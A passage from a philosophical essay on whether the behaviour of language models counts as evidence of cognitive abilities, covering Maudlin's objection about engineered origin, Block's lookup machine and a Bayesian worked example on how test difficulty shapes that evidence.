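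Maudlin's objection to the argument from behaviour is harder to answer. He thinks we may reasonably ask for more evidence from a system that engineers built to produce human-sounding text than from a person. Similarly, a glance is usually enough to recognise fruit in a shop, but it would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had been working hard to make things that only look like fruit. Where something came from is relevant evidence about what it is, so asking for more evidence isn't bias.

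But even with such evidence, behaviour is still informative. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing 2024) discusses a rule, recommended by some scientists, that behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if the system has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. The rule works well for Block's machine, where we learn nothing from further good answers once we know they are all stored. With a language model, we usually don't know whether the relevant feature is present, and behaviour can help us find out.

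Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has an internal process that tracks whether premises support a conclusion. Models with such a process pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time, and models without it pass 10 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it has the process rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent.

If models without the process passed the test half the time, the same success would raise the probability that a model has the process to only about 31 per cent. How much good behaviour counts as evidence therefore depends mainly on how hard the test is to pass without the process. Psychologists who study babies and animals have long had to design tests that are hard to pass in other ways, because they can't ask their subjects how they reached an answer. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other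 "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends using their methods for language models.
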